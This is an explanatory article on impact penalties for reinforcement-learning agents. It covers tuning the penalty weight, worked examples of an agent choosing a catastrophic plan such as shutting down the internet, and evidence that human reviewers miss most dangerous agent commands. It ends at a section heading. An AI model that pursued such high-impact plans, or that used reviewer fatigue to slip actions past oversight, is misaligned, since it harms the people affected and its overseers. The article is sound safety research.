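# The tradeoff between task performance and caution in impact-penalized agents

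## The penalty weight and how it can be set wrong

An impact penalty is a term that a designer subtracts from an agent's reward to discourage it from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. To calculate the penalty, the designer multiplies a measure of how much the agent has changed by a number called the penalty weight. If the weight is very large, the agent scores best by doing nothing, and if it is very small, the agent acts as though there were no penalty. There may be a setting in between at which the agent does its task and changes little else.

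### Reward, side effects and baselines

Most work on impact penalties comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time. The task reward is the designer's score for the job itself, and it may not match what the designer wants.

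A side effect is a change to the environment that the task does not require. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) illustrate the distinction with two examples in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. An agent told to get from A to B quickly may break a vase on the shortest path, even though going around it would take only a little longer. An agent told to make an omelette has to break eggs. Both changes are irreversible, but only the broken vase is a side effect. A ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase but also prevent the agent from making the omelette. A penalty is more flexible because a large enough task reward can outweigh it.

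Measuring change requires a baseline to compare with. The starting state, the obvious choice, works badly in a world that changes on its own. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid environments, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish toward a customer, and an agent penalized for every departure from the starting state takes the dish off the belt so that nobody eats it. Later proposals therefore mostly compare the agent's world with one in which the agent is inactive. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) uses the world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. Krakovna and colleagues compare with what happens when the agent takes a no-op, an action with the same effect as being off for one time step. An agent that never acts then has zero impact and no penalty, so any other plan is worth choosing only if it gains more reward than the penalty takes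 away.

### Why a designer would penalize impact

A designer may suspect that the task reward is wrong somewhere without knowing where. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI with the goal of filtering spam from an account. A weak system will sort messages, as intended, but a very powerful one could also satisfy the goal by shutting down the internet. The designer could add clauses forbidding specific actions, but the list has to grow with the system's power, and an omission may cause harm. Penalizing impact is an attempt to cover all the omissions at once.

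*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) argues for caution as a way to keep mistakes correctable. It describes reward design as a game in rounds, in which the designer writes a reward, the agent optimizes it, and the designer sees what went wrong and writes a better one. This works as long as the mistakes of one round don't prevent the next. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place is a nuisance, but no new reward function can repair expensive equipment that the robot has wrecked. An agent that changes little preserves the designer's options, even when neither of them yet knows the correct reward.

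There is also reason to think that change is a reasonable proxy for harm. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the ideal reward into one part for the task and another for how to treat the environment. The task part is fairly easy to write because the designer has been thinking about the task, but the environment part has to cover everything else. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so "leave things as they are" roughly approximates the environment part. The essay *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* makes a similar case for designers who have roughly the right objective and know it may contain mistakes, because the penalty guards against the objective's extreme optima.

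### The weighted objective

All of this leads to one formula:

$$\text{score} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \times \text{impact}, \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Lindner and colleagues apply the penalty at every time step and define impact as the deviation of the current state from the baseline state. They note that most proposals in the literature fit this form. The proposals differ in how they measure impact. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, averages how much harder the agent has made it to reach other states. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, measures changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. The formula is still in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP and replaces the fixed penalty weight λ with one that the system calibrates as it runs.

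Turner and colleagues say that λ loosely reflects how misspecified the designer believes the task reward is. Someone who trusts the reward completely would set λ to zero. Lindner and colleagues say λ can also be read as a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per unit of impact at which the agent would choose the same plan as under some hard cap on impact.

λ reflects the designer's attitude to impact, but it also converts units. Reward might be measured in messages filtered and impact in kilograms of waste, and λ puts them on a common scale so that the formula can subtract one from the other. A designer who switches from kilograms to grams multiplies every impact value by a thousand, and must divide λ by a thousand to leave the agent's behavior unchanged. A value such as λ = 0.1, given without units, therefore doesn't show how cautious an agent is.

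The notation differs between authors. Turner and colleagues and Lindner and colleagues write λ for the penalty weight. Armstrong and Levinstein write μ for the same quantity, in the objective U = u − μR, where u is the task reward and R is the impact penalty itself. A third convention divides impact by an allowance, also called R, so that R = 1/λ and a higher R means less caution. Below, λ always means the weight and R always means the allowance. (Krakovna and colleagues' β is λ under another name.)

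### Three plans

Suppose the task reward in the spam filter example is the share of spam that no longer arrives. The agent has three plans. Doing nothing earns a reward of 0 and has an impact of 0. Running an ordinary filter, the useful plan, stops half the spam for a reward of 0.5 and has an impact of 1. Shutting down the internet, the catastrophic plan, stops all of it for a reward of 1.0 and has an impact of 10. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and a serious measure would surely give the shutdown more than ten times the filter's impact.

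The three scores are 0, 0.5 − λ and 1.0 − 10λ. The useful plan beats doing nothing when 0.5 − λ is positive, that is, when λ is below 0.5. The catastrophic plan beats the useful one when

$$1.0 - 10\lambda > 0.5 - \lambda, \quad\text{so}\quad 9\lambda < 0.5, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda < \tfrac{1}{18} \approx 0.056.$$

The agent therefore does nothing when λ is above 0.5, chooses the useful plan when λ is between about 0.056 and 0.5, and chooses the catastrophic plan when λ is lower. The useful range corresponds to an allowance R between 2 and 18.

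| λ | Do nothing | Useful plan | Catastrophic plan | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −9 | nothing |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | −1 | useful |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.2 | useful |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | catastrophic |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | catastrophic |

In the row for λ = 0.08, the catastrophic plan scores better than doing nothing, and the agent avoids it only because the filter scores better still. An agent that failed to think of the filter would shut down the internet at this setting, and keeping it idle would require λ to stay above 0.1.

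The example also depends on the reward being capped at 1. If the reward had no upper limit and the shutdown earned 100, the shutdown would beat the filter at every weight at which the filter beats doing nothing, so no useful weight would exist. For this reason, Armstrong and Levinstein ask for a bounded task reward, and one where getting close to the maximum is not too hard.

In practice, a designer has to choose λ without knowing which plans the agent will find or how they will score on reward and impact. The safe range in this example looks wide, since its upper end is nine times its lower end, but a designer who could draw up the table would hardly need the penalty, because they could rule out the shutdown directly.

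### Inert and dangerous settings

The two ways of missing the safe range differ greatly in how much harm they do. A broken vase is an unwanted outcome but not a catastrophic one, so "catastrophic" needs a definition. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, judge outcomes by the designer's actual preferences and use two reference points. Baseline value is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is what the designer can expect from a course of events unrelated to human preferences, roughly a world without the benefits that past human activity has built up. An outcome below baseline value is detrimental, and it is more catastrophic the further it falls toward orthogonal value. On this scale, the spam filter is above the baseline, the inert agent is roughly at it, and the shutdown is far below it despite its perfect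 task reward.

An agent whose penalty weight is too high may do nothing, which wastes the money spent on it, but its owner can see the problem and lower the weight. The owner may discover that a weight is dangerously low only from the damage the agent does. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that the owner may not discover it even then, because the agent may foresee long-term effects of its actions that its overseers do not. This difference is a reason to err on the side of a higher weight.

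But this holds only where doing nothing is harmless. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where inaction probably ends in a crash. A no-op baseline assigns that crash an impact of zero. For tasks that need continuous control, the designer has to find another safe policy to use as the baseline, which Lindner and colleagues regard as an open problem.

Both failures occur in current language-model agents. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained such agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules, such as checking a precondition before acting. Their penalty, also written λ, applies to specific rule violations that a program can detect, so it is narrower than an impact penalty. Agents trained only on the outcome learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. When the penalty was the only training signal, task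 success fell to zero in every run. Training on both kept success high and reduced violations to nearly none, although reliable results also required giving agents credit for compliant actions and a few scripted demonstrations to start from.

An agent can learn to do nothing even when a useful plan would score best. The training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Early in training, every attempt at a hard task may fail and earn the same outcome reward. The scores then differ only by the penalty, and the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to stop acting.

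In these experiments, agents could become more cautious without becoming passive. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out through shell commands, the penalty cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. Task success was low with and without the penalty (about 10% and 12%, a difference within the noise). These results are more encouraging for penalties in general than for impact penalties, because Li and Shi's agents could do the whole task without incurring any penalty. An impact measure usually penalizes the task itself, as with the spam filter, which receives a penalty of 1.

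### A bad measure and a bad weight

An impact-penalized agent may misbehave because of the penalty weight or because of the impact measure, and adjusting the weight can't fix a measure that ranks plans in the wrong order. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a chemical plant. The agent's reward is the production rate, and its penalty is the mass of waste the plant releases compared with an idle plant. Some reactions produce harmless waste, such as oxygen, and others produce toxic waste. Suppose a toxic reaction and a harmless one both earn a reward of 0.5, but the toxic one releases 1 unit of waste and the harmless one releases 2. With a penalty weight of λ, the toxic reaction scores 0.5 − λ and the harmless one 0.5 − 2λ, so no positive λ ranks the harmless one higher. If λ is high enough, the agent leaves the plant idle, and any lower value risks a release of toxic waste.

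Krakovna and colleagues found a related failure in an experiment where an agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The shortest path leaves the box stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer one leaves it where the agent can still move it. One simple impact measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. Neither push is exactly reversible, so both receive the maximum impact of 1, the penalties cancel out, and the agent takes the short path whatever the weight. This measure failed with every baseline they tried. Relative reachability assigns a larger penalty to the short path because a cornered box puts more states out of reach, so the weight can affect which path the agent takes.

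Even with a correct impact measure, designers must still choose how strongly to apply the penalty. In the spam example, the measure correctly assigns a small impact to the filter, a large one to the shutdown, and none to doing nothing. The agent is still useless at λ = 1 and disastrous at λ = 0.05. Naiff and Goel therefore call it an open problem to turn even a correct impact penalty into a satisfactory constraint on an agent's behavior.

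## Lowering the penalty until the agent acts

A designer who can't calculate a good penalty weight could search for one. Armstrong and Levinstein, in a paper they wrote in 2015 and posted online in 2017, call this tuning the dial. The designer starts with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lowers it gradually until the agent does something that raises the task reward. Starting with too high a weight wastes only time, and the method seems to require no knowledge of the agent's plans.

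Lowering the penalty until the agent acts is the most obvious option, according to Armstrong and Levinstein, but they argue that it isn't especially safe. The range of penalty weights at which the agent acts without being dangerous may be so narrow that a single reduction skips it. There may also be no such range, because any action people notice may have large consequences. They consider this second problem the method's central failure.

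The designer also can't use the task reward to decide when to stop lowering the penalty. Filtering spam raises the reward, but so does shutting down the internet. If the designer lowers the penalty past the safe range in one step, they will see the increase in reward they were hoping for even though the agent is carrying out a catastrophic plan.

### A range thinner than one step

In the spam filter example, the top of the safe range was nine times the bottom. Suppose instead that the useful plan has a reward of 0.5 and an impact of 2, while the catastrophic plan has a reward of 1.0 and an impact of 4.1. The useful plan beats doing nothing when 0.5 − 2λ is positive, so when λ is below 0.25. The catastrophic plan beats the useful one when

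$$1.0 - 4.1\lambda > 0.5 - 2\lambda, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda < \tfrac{0.5}{2.1} \approx 0.238.$$

The safe range runs from about 0.238 to 0.25.

| λ | Do nothing | Useful plan | Catastrophic plan | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.23 | nothing |
| 0.26 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.066 | nothing |
| 0.24 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.016 | useful |
| 0.23 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.057 | catastrophic |
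| 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 | catastrophic |

A designer who starts at λ = 1 and lowers it in steps of 0.1 sees an inert agent at the first eight settings. At the ninth, 0.2, the agent carries out the catastrophic plan, and nothing in the earlier trials indicated that it would. Steps of 0.01 would have worked because they include 0.24. Any step size smaller than the width of the working range, about 0.012, will include at least one setting inside it.

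The designer doesn't know how wide the safe range is. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine someone who spends a million steps lowering the weight through the inert range and then crosses the whole safe range on the next one. Lindner and colleagues make the same point about any fixed step size, and add that other common tuning procedures share this weakness. A small enough step would find any given safe range, but the designer has to pick the step before knowing the range, which could always be narrower than the step. Cutting the weight by a fixed percentage saves time (at 4% per step, going from 10,000 to the range above takes 260 steps, compared with about a million steps of 0.01), but the designer still has to guess how narrow the range is when choosing the percentage.

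The range is narrow in this example because the two plans offer nearly the same reward per unit of impact: 0.25 for the useful plan and about 0.244 for the catastrophic one. If the catastrophic plan had twice the impact, the bottom of the range would drop to about 0.08. If its impact were 4 or less, there would be no range. Armstrong and Levinstein say only that a narrow range is conceivable, and they don't estimate how often real tasks have one. Naiff and Goel similarly argue that the method assumes a smooth transition from "safe and ineffective" to "harmful and effective", and that without one the range may be unstable as well as hard to find.

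Researchers who train language models also run into narrow ranges of workable penalty weights, although they penalize unsafe answers rather than impact. *TherapyGym* (2026), a project on training therapy chatbots, tried four weights for its safety penalty. The rate of safety violations was 0.43 with a weight of 0 and 0.13 with a weight of 0.1, which the project adopted. Weights of 0.2 and 1.0 often pushed the total reward below zero early on and made training unstable. Lowering the weight from 1.0 in steps of 0.2 would have skipped 0.1, the only one of the four that worked.

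*BSO* (2026), which presents a method for training language models to be safe, tested eight penalty strengths between 5 and 50 on a small model. Low values hardly made the model less harmful. A value of 30 gave the best balance of harmlessness and helpfulness. At 40 and above, the model avoided risky answers more strongly but became no more harmless. Raising the penalty therefore does not always make a model safer, at least in this kind of training.

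These projects could safely try bad settings, since a bad answer in a test harms nobody, and they could compare results from settings above and below the useful range. Armstrong and Levinstein's worry applies when the only way to test a penalty weight is to let a powerful agent act under it.

### Large consequences from any visible action

The second objection starts from Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, a world in which nobody turned the AI on. If it's clear that the AI has done something, people may report and comment on it, and the news may influence AI development, economic policy or philosophy. An AI that can predict these effects has to count them as impact, even if all it did was filter some spam. It then has to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

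This can eliminate the safe range. Suppose that being noticed adds the same amount of impact, K, to every plan except doing nothing. In the original spam example, the filter then scores 0.5 − (1 + K)λ and the internet shutdown scores 1.0 − (10 + K)λ. When K is 0, the safe range is wide. When K reaches 8, both plans start to beat doing nothing at the same weight, about 0.056, and the range has closed. When K is 100, the shutdown beats doing nothing below about 0.0091, but the filter does so only below about 0.0050. The agent therefore shuts down the internet first, however slowly the designer lowers the weight. The shutdown's extra impact of 9 matters little when both plans have an impact of more than 100, so the agent chooses the plan with the higher reward.

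How serious this is depends on the baseline and the impact measure. The first message from a new kind of AI might change policy. But later proposals mostly compare the agent with an idle version of itself, so the AI exists in both worlds, and another day of spam filtering is unlikely to attract public attention. Armstrong and Levinstein say only that low impact "might be impossible" in such cases. They also suggest keeping the AI in a sealed box so that outsiders can't tell whether it is on. This removes the effects of its existence but not those of its output, so they also look for ways to exempt a chosen effect from the penalty.

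### Chaotic environments

An action can also have a large measured impact that nobody notices. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences grow until they change the whole state. A robot that crosses a room disturbs the air, and some weeks later the weather differs from what it would have been. Lindner and colleagues argue that an impact measure that compares the world with and without the action will penalize almost every action heavily. The agent then does nothing unless the penalty weight is very small. At such a small weight, it may cause real damage, because the measure can't distinguish damage from ordinary chaotic change.

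The arithmetic is the same as before, except that K now comes from chaos. The article *low impact*, from the alignment reference site Arbital, considers the extreme case in which every action already has the maximum impact. If that maximum is M, the useful plan scores 0.5 − λM and the catastrophic one 1.0 − λM, so the catastrophic plan wins whatever the weight λ. In the article's example, an AI that can't avoid rearranging the atmosphere has no reason not to send a hurricane wherever it would be convenient. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, had already required that a measure not raise so many false alarms that no strategy counts as low impact.

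The problem gets worse as agents become more capable. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent with a better model of physics can trace more of the distant effects of its actions, and so finds more impact in everything it does. Making the agent worse at prediction would be a poor solution, because it needs to predict side effects to avoid them. *Low impact* describes how a penalty weight that works at first could later fail. A weak AI may model the world with only a few causal links, so it predicts that most of its plans will leave most things unchanged, and the penalty works as intended. Once the AI learns that every action affects everything, the same penalty may stop distinguishing between plans.

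Sensitivity to the agent's actions is only sometimes a problem. Lindner and colleagues separate typical actions, such as moving, which an agent needs for most tasks, from atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. If only the atypical actions have chaotic effects, penalizing them heavily does little harm to task performance.

Otherwise, the remedy is to change the impact measure. Armstrong and Levinstein anticipated the difficulty and argued that unpredictable effects should count as low impact. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The effect is large, but many other small events could have caused it. They therefore compare the probabilities of outcomes with the AI on and off, using coarse variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing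 numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a hurricane on a certain day next year at 5% whether the AI is on or off. The difference is zero, even though the hurricane might happen in only one of the two cases. *The mathematics of reduced impact* specifies estimating each probability separately and then subtracting. Estimating the difference directly would reintroduce the AI's chaotic effects on the weather, because the estimate would then depend on whether this particular AI causes that particular hurricane. An AI that deliberately steered a hurricane would raise one probability well above the other, so the measure would detect it.

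*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of simulated environments for testing side effects, uses a version of this idea. The environments are chaotic, so a single run without the agent is a poor baseline. The test instead lets the world continue after the agent has finished, samples many states, and compares them with states sampled from a run in which the agent never acted. This takes a lot of computing, and *SafeLife 1.0* recommends it mainly for scoring an agent at the end of an episode, not for penalizing it during training. Lindner and colleagues, writing in 2021, knew of no impact penalty that compared probabilities in this way. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri examined three leading methods, including relative reachability and AUP. They argued, without running experiments, that none is ready for chaotic environments that the agent can only partly observe,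 because the methods have to simulate the future to count delayed effects, and errors in the simulation build up.

Comparing probabilities also has a drawback. *Low impact* raises the question of whether releasing poison would be acceptable as long as nobody knows who will be hurt. Coarse variables partly solve this problem, because the total number of poisonings is predictable even when the victims aren't. But the designer has to include a variable that captures the harm. Lindner and colleagues add that the weather is still chaotic when described coarsely, and that an advanced AI may replace the designer's variables with more detailed ones.

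### The chemical plant

Searching for a weight also fails when the measure ranks plans in the wrong order, as in Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant example. With the numbers used earlier, the toxic reaction earns the same reward as the harmless one but produces half the waste. As the designer lowers the weight λ from 1, the plant stays idle until λ falls below 0.5, and then the agent starts the toxic reaction. The toxic reaction scores higher than the harmless one at every positive weight, so lowering λ in smaller steps would not help.

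Correcting the measure would solve the problem, but the designer would have to know which waste is toxic, and in Lindner and colleagues' example the possible reactions are unknown in advance. If each unit of toxic waste counted as ten, the toxic reaction would score 0.5 − 10λ and the harmless one still 0.5 − 2λ. The agent would then choose the harmless reaction at every weight λ between 0 and 0.25, so even a careless search for a weight would probably succeed.

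With AUP, the designer can express which side effects matter by choosing which other goals the measure tracks. Choosing those goals well across every situation is hard for the same reason that writing a complete reward is hard. A measure that ignores whether a change is good or bad can also discourage beneficial changes. For example, if the agent found a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing its job, the penalty would discourage it from doing so.

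### Inspecting plans before they run

So far, the designer has learned what a weight does by letting the agent act. The agent could instead write out its plan and wait for approval. If the plan is to do nothing, the designer lowers the weight, and if the plan is catastrophic, the designer rejects it and raises the weight again.

Overshooting then leads only to a rejected plan, so the steps can be large. In the thin-range example, the agent is inert at 0.3 and proposes the catastrophic plan at 0.2. The designer tries the midpoint, 0.25, where the useful plan only ties with doing nothing, and we assume the agent stays idle. The next two midpoints are 0.225 and 0.2375, and the agent proposes the catastrophic plan at both. At the next midpoint, 0.24375, it proposes the useful plan. The designer has found a range 0.012 wide without knowing its width, but had to recognize a catastrophic plan three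 times to do so.

People often miss dangerous actions when they review an agent's requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request for permission with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. A reviewer with an 89% success rate and independent errors would catch three catastrophic plans in a row about 70% of the time.

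Users may review whole plans more carefully than single commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But a user may reject a plan for many reasons besides danger. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found in user studies that people reviewing an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

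Small steps and inspection therefore work better together. If a safe range exists and the steps are small enough, the first plan other than doing nothing is the useful one. The reviewer is a second safeguard in case the steps were too large. A program can discard the thousands of plans to do nothing, so that the reviewer doesn't get used to approving harmless proposals.

A powerful agent's plan may be much harder to judge than a shell command. Naiff and Goel worry that an agent may foresee effects that its overseers don't, and this concern applies to a written plan as much as to an action. They connect it to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer. A long plan also contains more details than anyone can examine. The article *low impact* proposes using the impact measure to sort a plan's consequences by size, so that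 the operators look at the largest first. A commenter doubts that this is enough, because ten people who can each make 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day will miss a catastrophic item that is 1,000th on the list.

The designer could also test the agent where it can't do harm. Lindner and colleagues recommend testing each choice of baseline, measure and weight in a series of increasingly realistic environments. A trading system, for example, can run on historical prices and then on deliberately extreme ones. These tests would reveal a bad measure or a narrow range of workable weights before the agent is deployed, provided that it finds the same plans in testing as it will in deployment.

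Testing and inspection can't create a safe range of penalty weights if none exists. If chaos or publicity adds a large impact to every action, the reviewer will first see plans to do nothing and then, as the weight is lowered, catastrophic ones. At the chemical plant, a reviewer who knew which waste was toxic could reject the toxic reaction at every weight. The plant would stay idle, but the designer would learn that the impact measure was wrong before anything leaked.

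## Turner's proof of a safe range of settings

A gradual search for a penalty weight can skip a safe range narrower than one step, and it fails if no safe range exists. A designer would therefore like to know in advance that the range exists and roughly how wide it is. In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2020), worked out conditions that guarantee this. Turner is also the first author of *Conservative Agency*. His main result uses only four numbers, two rewards and two impacts.

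The guarantee depends on a gap in impact between catastrophic plans and ordinary ones. If sensible ways of doing a job change the world only a little and disastrous ways change it a great deal, a penalty can be severe enough to rule out the disasters and still leave the sensible plans worth doing. The post shows how large the gap has to be.

### How a higher allowance changes the agent's plan

TurnTrout uses the impact allowance R, the inverse of the penalty weight λ. The score of a plan with task reward u and impact I is then

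$$\text{score} = u - \frac{I}{R}.$$

R is the amount of impact the agent will accept for one more unit of reward. Raising R gradually is the same as lowering λ gradually.

Both u and I are measured over a complete plan. For a reinforcement-learning agent, u is a policy's total reward from the starting state onward, and I is its total impact over the same period, with later steps counting for less in both.

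Suppose plan b earns more reward than plan a and has at least as much impact. Plan b scores higher when

$$u_b - \frac{I_b}{R} > u_a - \frac{I_a}{R}, \quad\text{so}\quad u_b - u_a > \frac{I_b - I_a}{R}, \quad\text{so}\quad R > \frac{I_b - I_a}{u_b - u_a}.$$

Plan b therefore overtakes plan a when R exceeds b's extra impact divided by its extra reward. In the spam example, the filter has 1 more unit of impact than doing nothing and earns 0.5 more reward, so it overtakes doing nothing at R = 2. The internet shutdown has 9 more units of impact than the filter and earns 0.5 more reward, so it overtakes the filter at R = 18.

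The right-hand side doesn't depend on R, so once b scores higher than a, it does so at every higher R. As R rises, the agent moves to plans with more reward and more impact and never returns to a plan it has left.

When R is low enough, the agent picks the plan with the least impact, however little that plan achieves. TurnTrout gives the example of one plan with a reward of 0 and an impact of 0.99, and another with a reward of a billion and an impact of 1. The second plan has a billion more reward for only 0.01 more impact, so the agent prefers it when R is above 10⁻¹¹, but still prefers the first plan when R is below that.

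If there are finitely many plans, a high enough R makes the agent choose the plan with the highest task reward, or the one with the least impact if several tie. The overtaking rule gives a finite value of R at which the highest-reward plan passes each of the others, and above the largest of these values it beats them all. In TurnTrout's words, low-impact agents are "naive maximizers in the limit". A designer who keeps raising R will eventually get an ordinary maximizer, with all the dangers the penalty was meant to prevent, so a safe search also needs a rule for when to stop.

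### Lawns and newspapers

The post's title refers to diminishing returns, which TurnTrout illustrates with odd jobs, where the reward is money and the impact is time. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for 1 hour, a newspaper route pays $45 for 4 hours, and tending a garden pays $15 for 1 hour. R is now in hours per dollar, and its inverse is the value the worker puts on an hour.

The garden is never the best choice, because the lawn pays more for the same hour. The newspaper route pays 11.25 dollars an hour, but it isn't the best choice for everyone who values their time at less than that. Even a worker who values an hour at exactly 11.25 dollars should mow the lawn, because after subtracting the value of the time, the lawn is worth 8.75 dollars, the garden 3.75 and the route 0.

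The worker has to compare the route with the lawn, since the lawn is what they would otherwise do. The route pays $25 more for 3 more hours, or about $8.33 an hour, so only someone who values their time at less than that should deliver newspapers.

| Switch | Extra hours | Extra dollars | R at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to lawn | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Nothing to newspapers | 4 | 45 | 0.089 |
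| Lawn to newspapers | 3 | 25 | 0.12 |

TurnTrout proves that whenever one plan overtakes the agent's current plan before a more rewarding one does, the more rewarding plan takes over later than it would have without the first. The table shows why. The route's overall ratio, 0.089, is the dollar-weighted average of the ratios for the first 20 dollars (0.05) and the next 25 (0.12). The first ratio is below the average, so the second must be above it.

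This effect also delays catastrophes. If the agent could only shut down the internet or do nothing, it would switch to the shutdown at R = 10. Because it can also run the filter, it doesn't switch to the shutdown until R = 18. An agent that already has a decent plan gains only part of the catastrophic plan's reward by switching, but incurs most of its impact.

### A buffer before the first catastrophe

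A designer with a full list of plans could calculate which one is best at each value of R. TurnTrout's procedure starts with the plan that has the least impact, finds the plan that overtakes it first, and then repeats the search from that plan. The work grows with the square of the number of plans, and a capable agent usually has far too many, so the designer needs bounds that can be found without the list.

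Let R₁ be an allowance by which the agent has certainly begun to do satisfactory work, and let R₂ be an allowance below which no catastrophic plan can score best. TurnTrout says there is an α-buffer, for some positive α, when

$$\frac{R_2}{R_1} \ge 1 + \alpha.$$

With a 1-buffer, R has to be at least twice as high for a catastrophe as for useful work. In the spam example, the two allowances are 2 and 18, so the ratio is 9 and α is 8. In the thin-range example from the previous section, they are 4 and 4.2, so α is only 0.05.

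Diminishing returns make R₁ hard to determine. Suppose the designer has in mind a satisfactory plan with a reward of 0.7, but another plan has a reward of 0.6999999 and slightly less impact. The allowance at which the first plan scores higher than the second is the extra impact divided by the reward difference of 10⁻⁷, which may be enormous. TurnTrout notes that such small differences are realistic when a computer stores rewards as 32-bit numbers. A guarantee about when one particular plan appears could then be off by a factor of ten million.

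But the designer would be just as happy with the second plan. The post's main result, Theorem 11, therefore uses a range of acceptable rewards instead of a single plan.

### The theorem

The theorem is easiest to follow if task rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can always do nothing, which has zero impact. The designer supplies four numbers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Reward of the best satisfactory plan | 0.7 |
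| L | Lowest reward that counts as satisfactory | 0.4 |
| S | Upper limit on the impact of satisfactory plans | 1 |
| C | Lower limit on the impact of catastrophic plans | 10 |

The values come from TurnTrout's example, in which catastrophes have at least ten times the impact of reasonable plans, the best and worst reasonable plans differ by 0.3 in reward, and the worst earns 0.4. Setting S to 1 only fixes the unit of impact. S doesn't have to cover any plan that the agent would never choose because another plan earns more reward with no more impact.

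The first step is to find R₁. Compare the best satisfactory plan with any plan that earns less than L. The satisfactory plan earns more than H − L extra, and its extra impact is at most S, since no plan has less than zero impact. By the overtaking rule, it is ahead once R reaches

$$R_1 = \frac{S}{H - L} = \frac{1}{0.3} \approx 3.3.$$

From then on, no plan with a reward below L can score best.

The second step is to find R₂. A catastrophic plan earns at most 1 and has an impact of at least C, so its score is at most 1 − C/R. If R is below C, that score is negative. Doing nothing scores at least 0, so the catastrophic plan can't be the best. This gives R₂ = C, or 10 in the example.

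Between R₁ and R₂, the agent's plan earns at least L and isn't catastrophic. (It may earn more than H with an impact somewhere between S and C. The proof shows only that such a plan falls short of catastrophe, so the designer has to decide whether it is acceptable.) Dividing R₂ by R₁ gives the simple form of the buffer criterion:

$$\frac{C}{S}\,(H - L) \ge 1 + \alpha.$$

With the example's numbers, the left side is 10 × 0.3 = 3, so the plans have a 2-buffer.

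The refined form uses the fact that by R₁ the agent has something better to do than nothing. Compare the catastrophe with a satisfactory plan, which earns at least L and has an impact of at most S. Switching to the catastrophe brings at most 1 − L more reward and at least C − S more impact. The catastrophe therefore can't take over until R reaches

$$R_2' = \frac{C - S}{1 - L} = \frac{9}{0.6} = 15,$$

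and the criterion becomes

$$\left(\frac{C}{S} - 1\right)\frac{H - L}{1 - L} \ge 1 + \alpha.$$

The left side is now 9 × 0.3/0.6 = 4.5, so α is 3.5. TurnTrout mistakenly calls this "4.5-buffering". The ratio is 4.5, and the buffer is the ratio minus one. The same passage correctly gives 2 for the simple form.

The refined bound is higher than the simple one only when C/S is greater than 1/L (2.5 here), although TurnTrout states that it is always higher. If L is 0.1, H is 0.9 and catastrophes have twice the impact of satisfactory plans, the simple form gives a ratio of 1.6 and the refined form about 0.89. Both bounds on R₂ are valid, so the designer can use whichever is higher.

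The same assumptions imply an even higher bound. The first step of the proof already relies on a satisfactory plan that earns H. A catastrophic plan has to beat that plan as well, and it can earn at most 1 − H more. The agent therefore can't prefer a catastrophe until R reaches (C − S)/(1 − H), which is 30 in the example.

| Plan that the catastrophe has to beat | R₂ | R₂/R₁ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
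| Doing nothing (simple form) | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| A satisfactory plan earning L (refined form) | 15 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| The satisfactory plan earning H | 30 | 9 | 8 |

The higher bounds assume that the agent finds the satisfactory plans. An agent that overlooks all of them might choose a catastrophe once R is above 10. The simple bound is safer for an imperfect planner because it assumes only that the agent considers doing nothing.

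A designer can also use the criterion to judge an impact measure, by working out how large a gap the measure must put between catastrophes and satisfactory plans. In one of the post's exercises, satisfactory plans earn between 0.5 and 0.7, and the designer wants a 2.6-buffer. The refined form requires (C/S − 1) × 0.2/0.5 to be at least 3.6, so the measure must assign every catastrophe at least ten times the impact of any satisfactory plan.

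### Steps that can't skip the range

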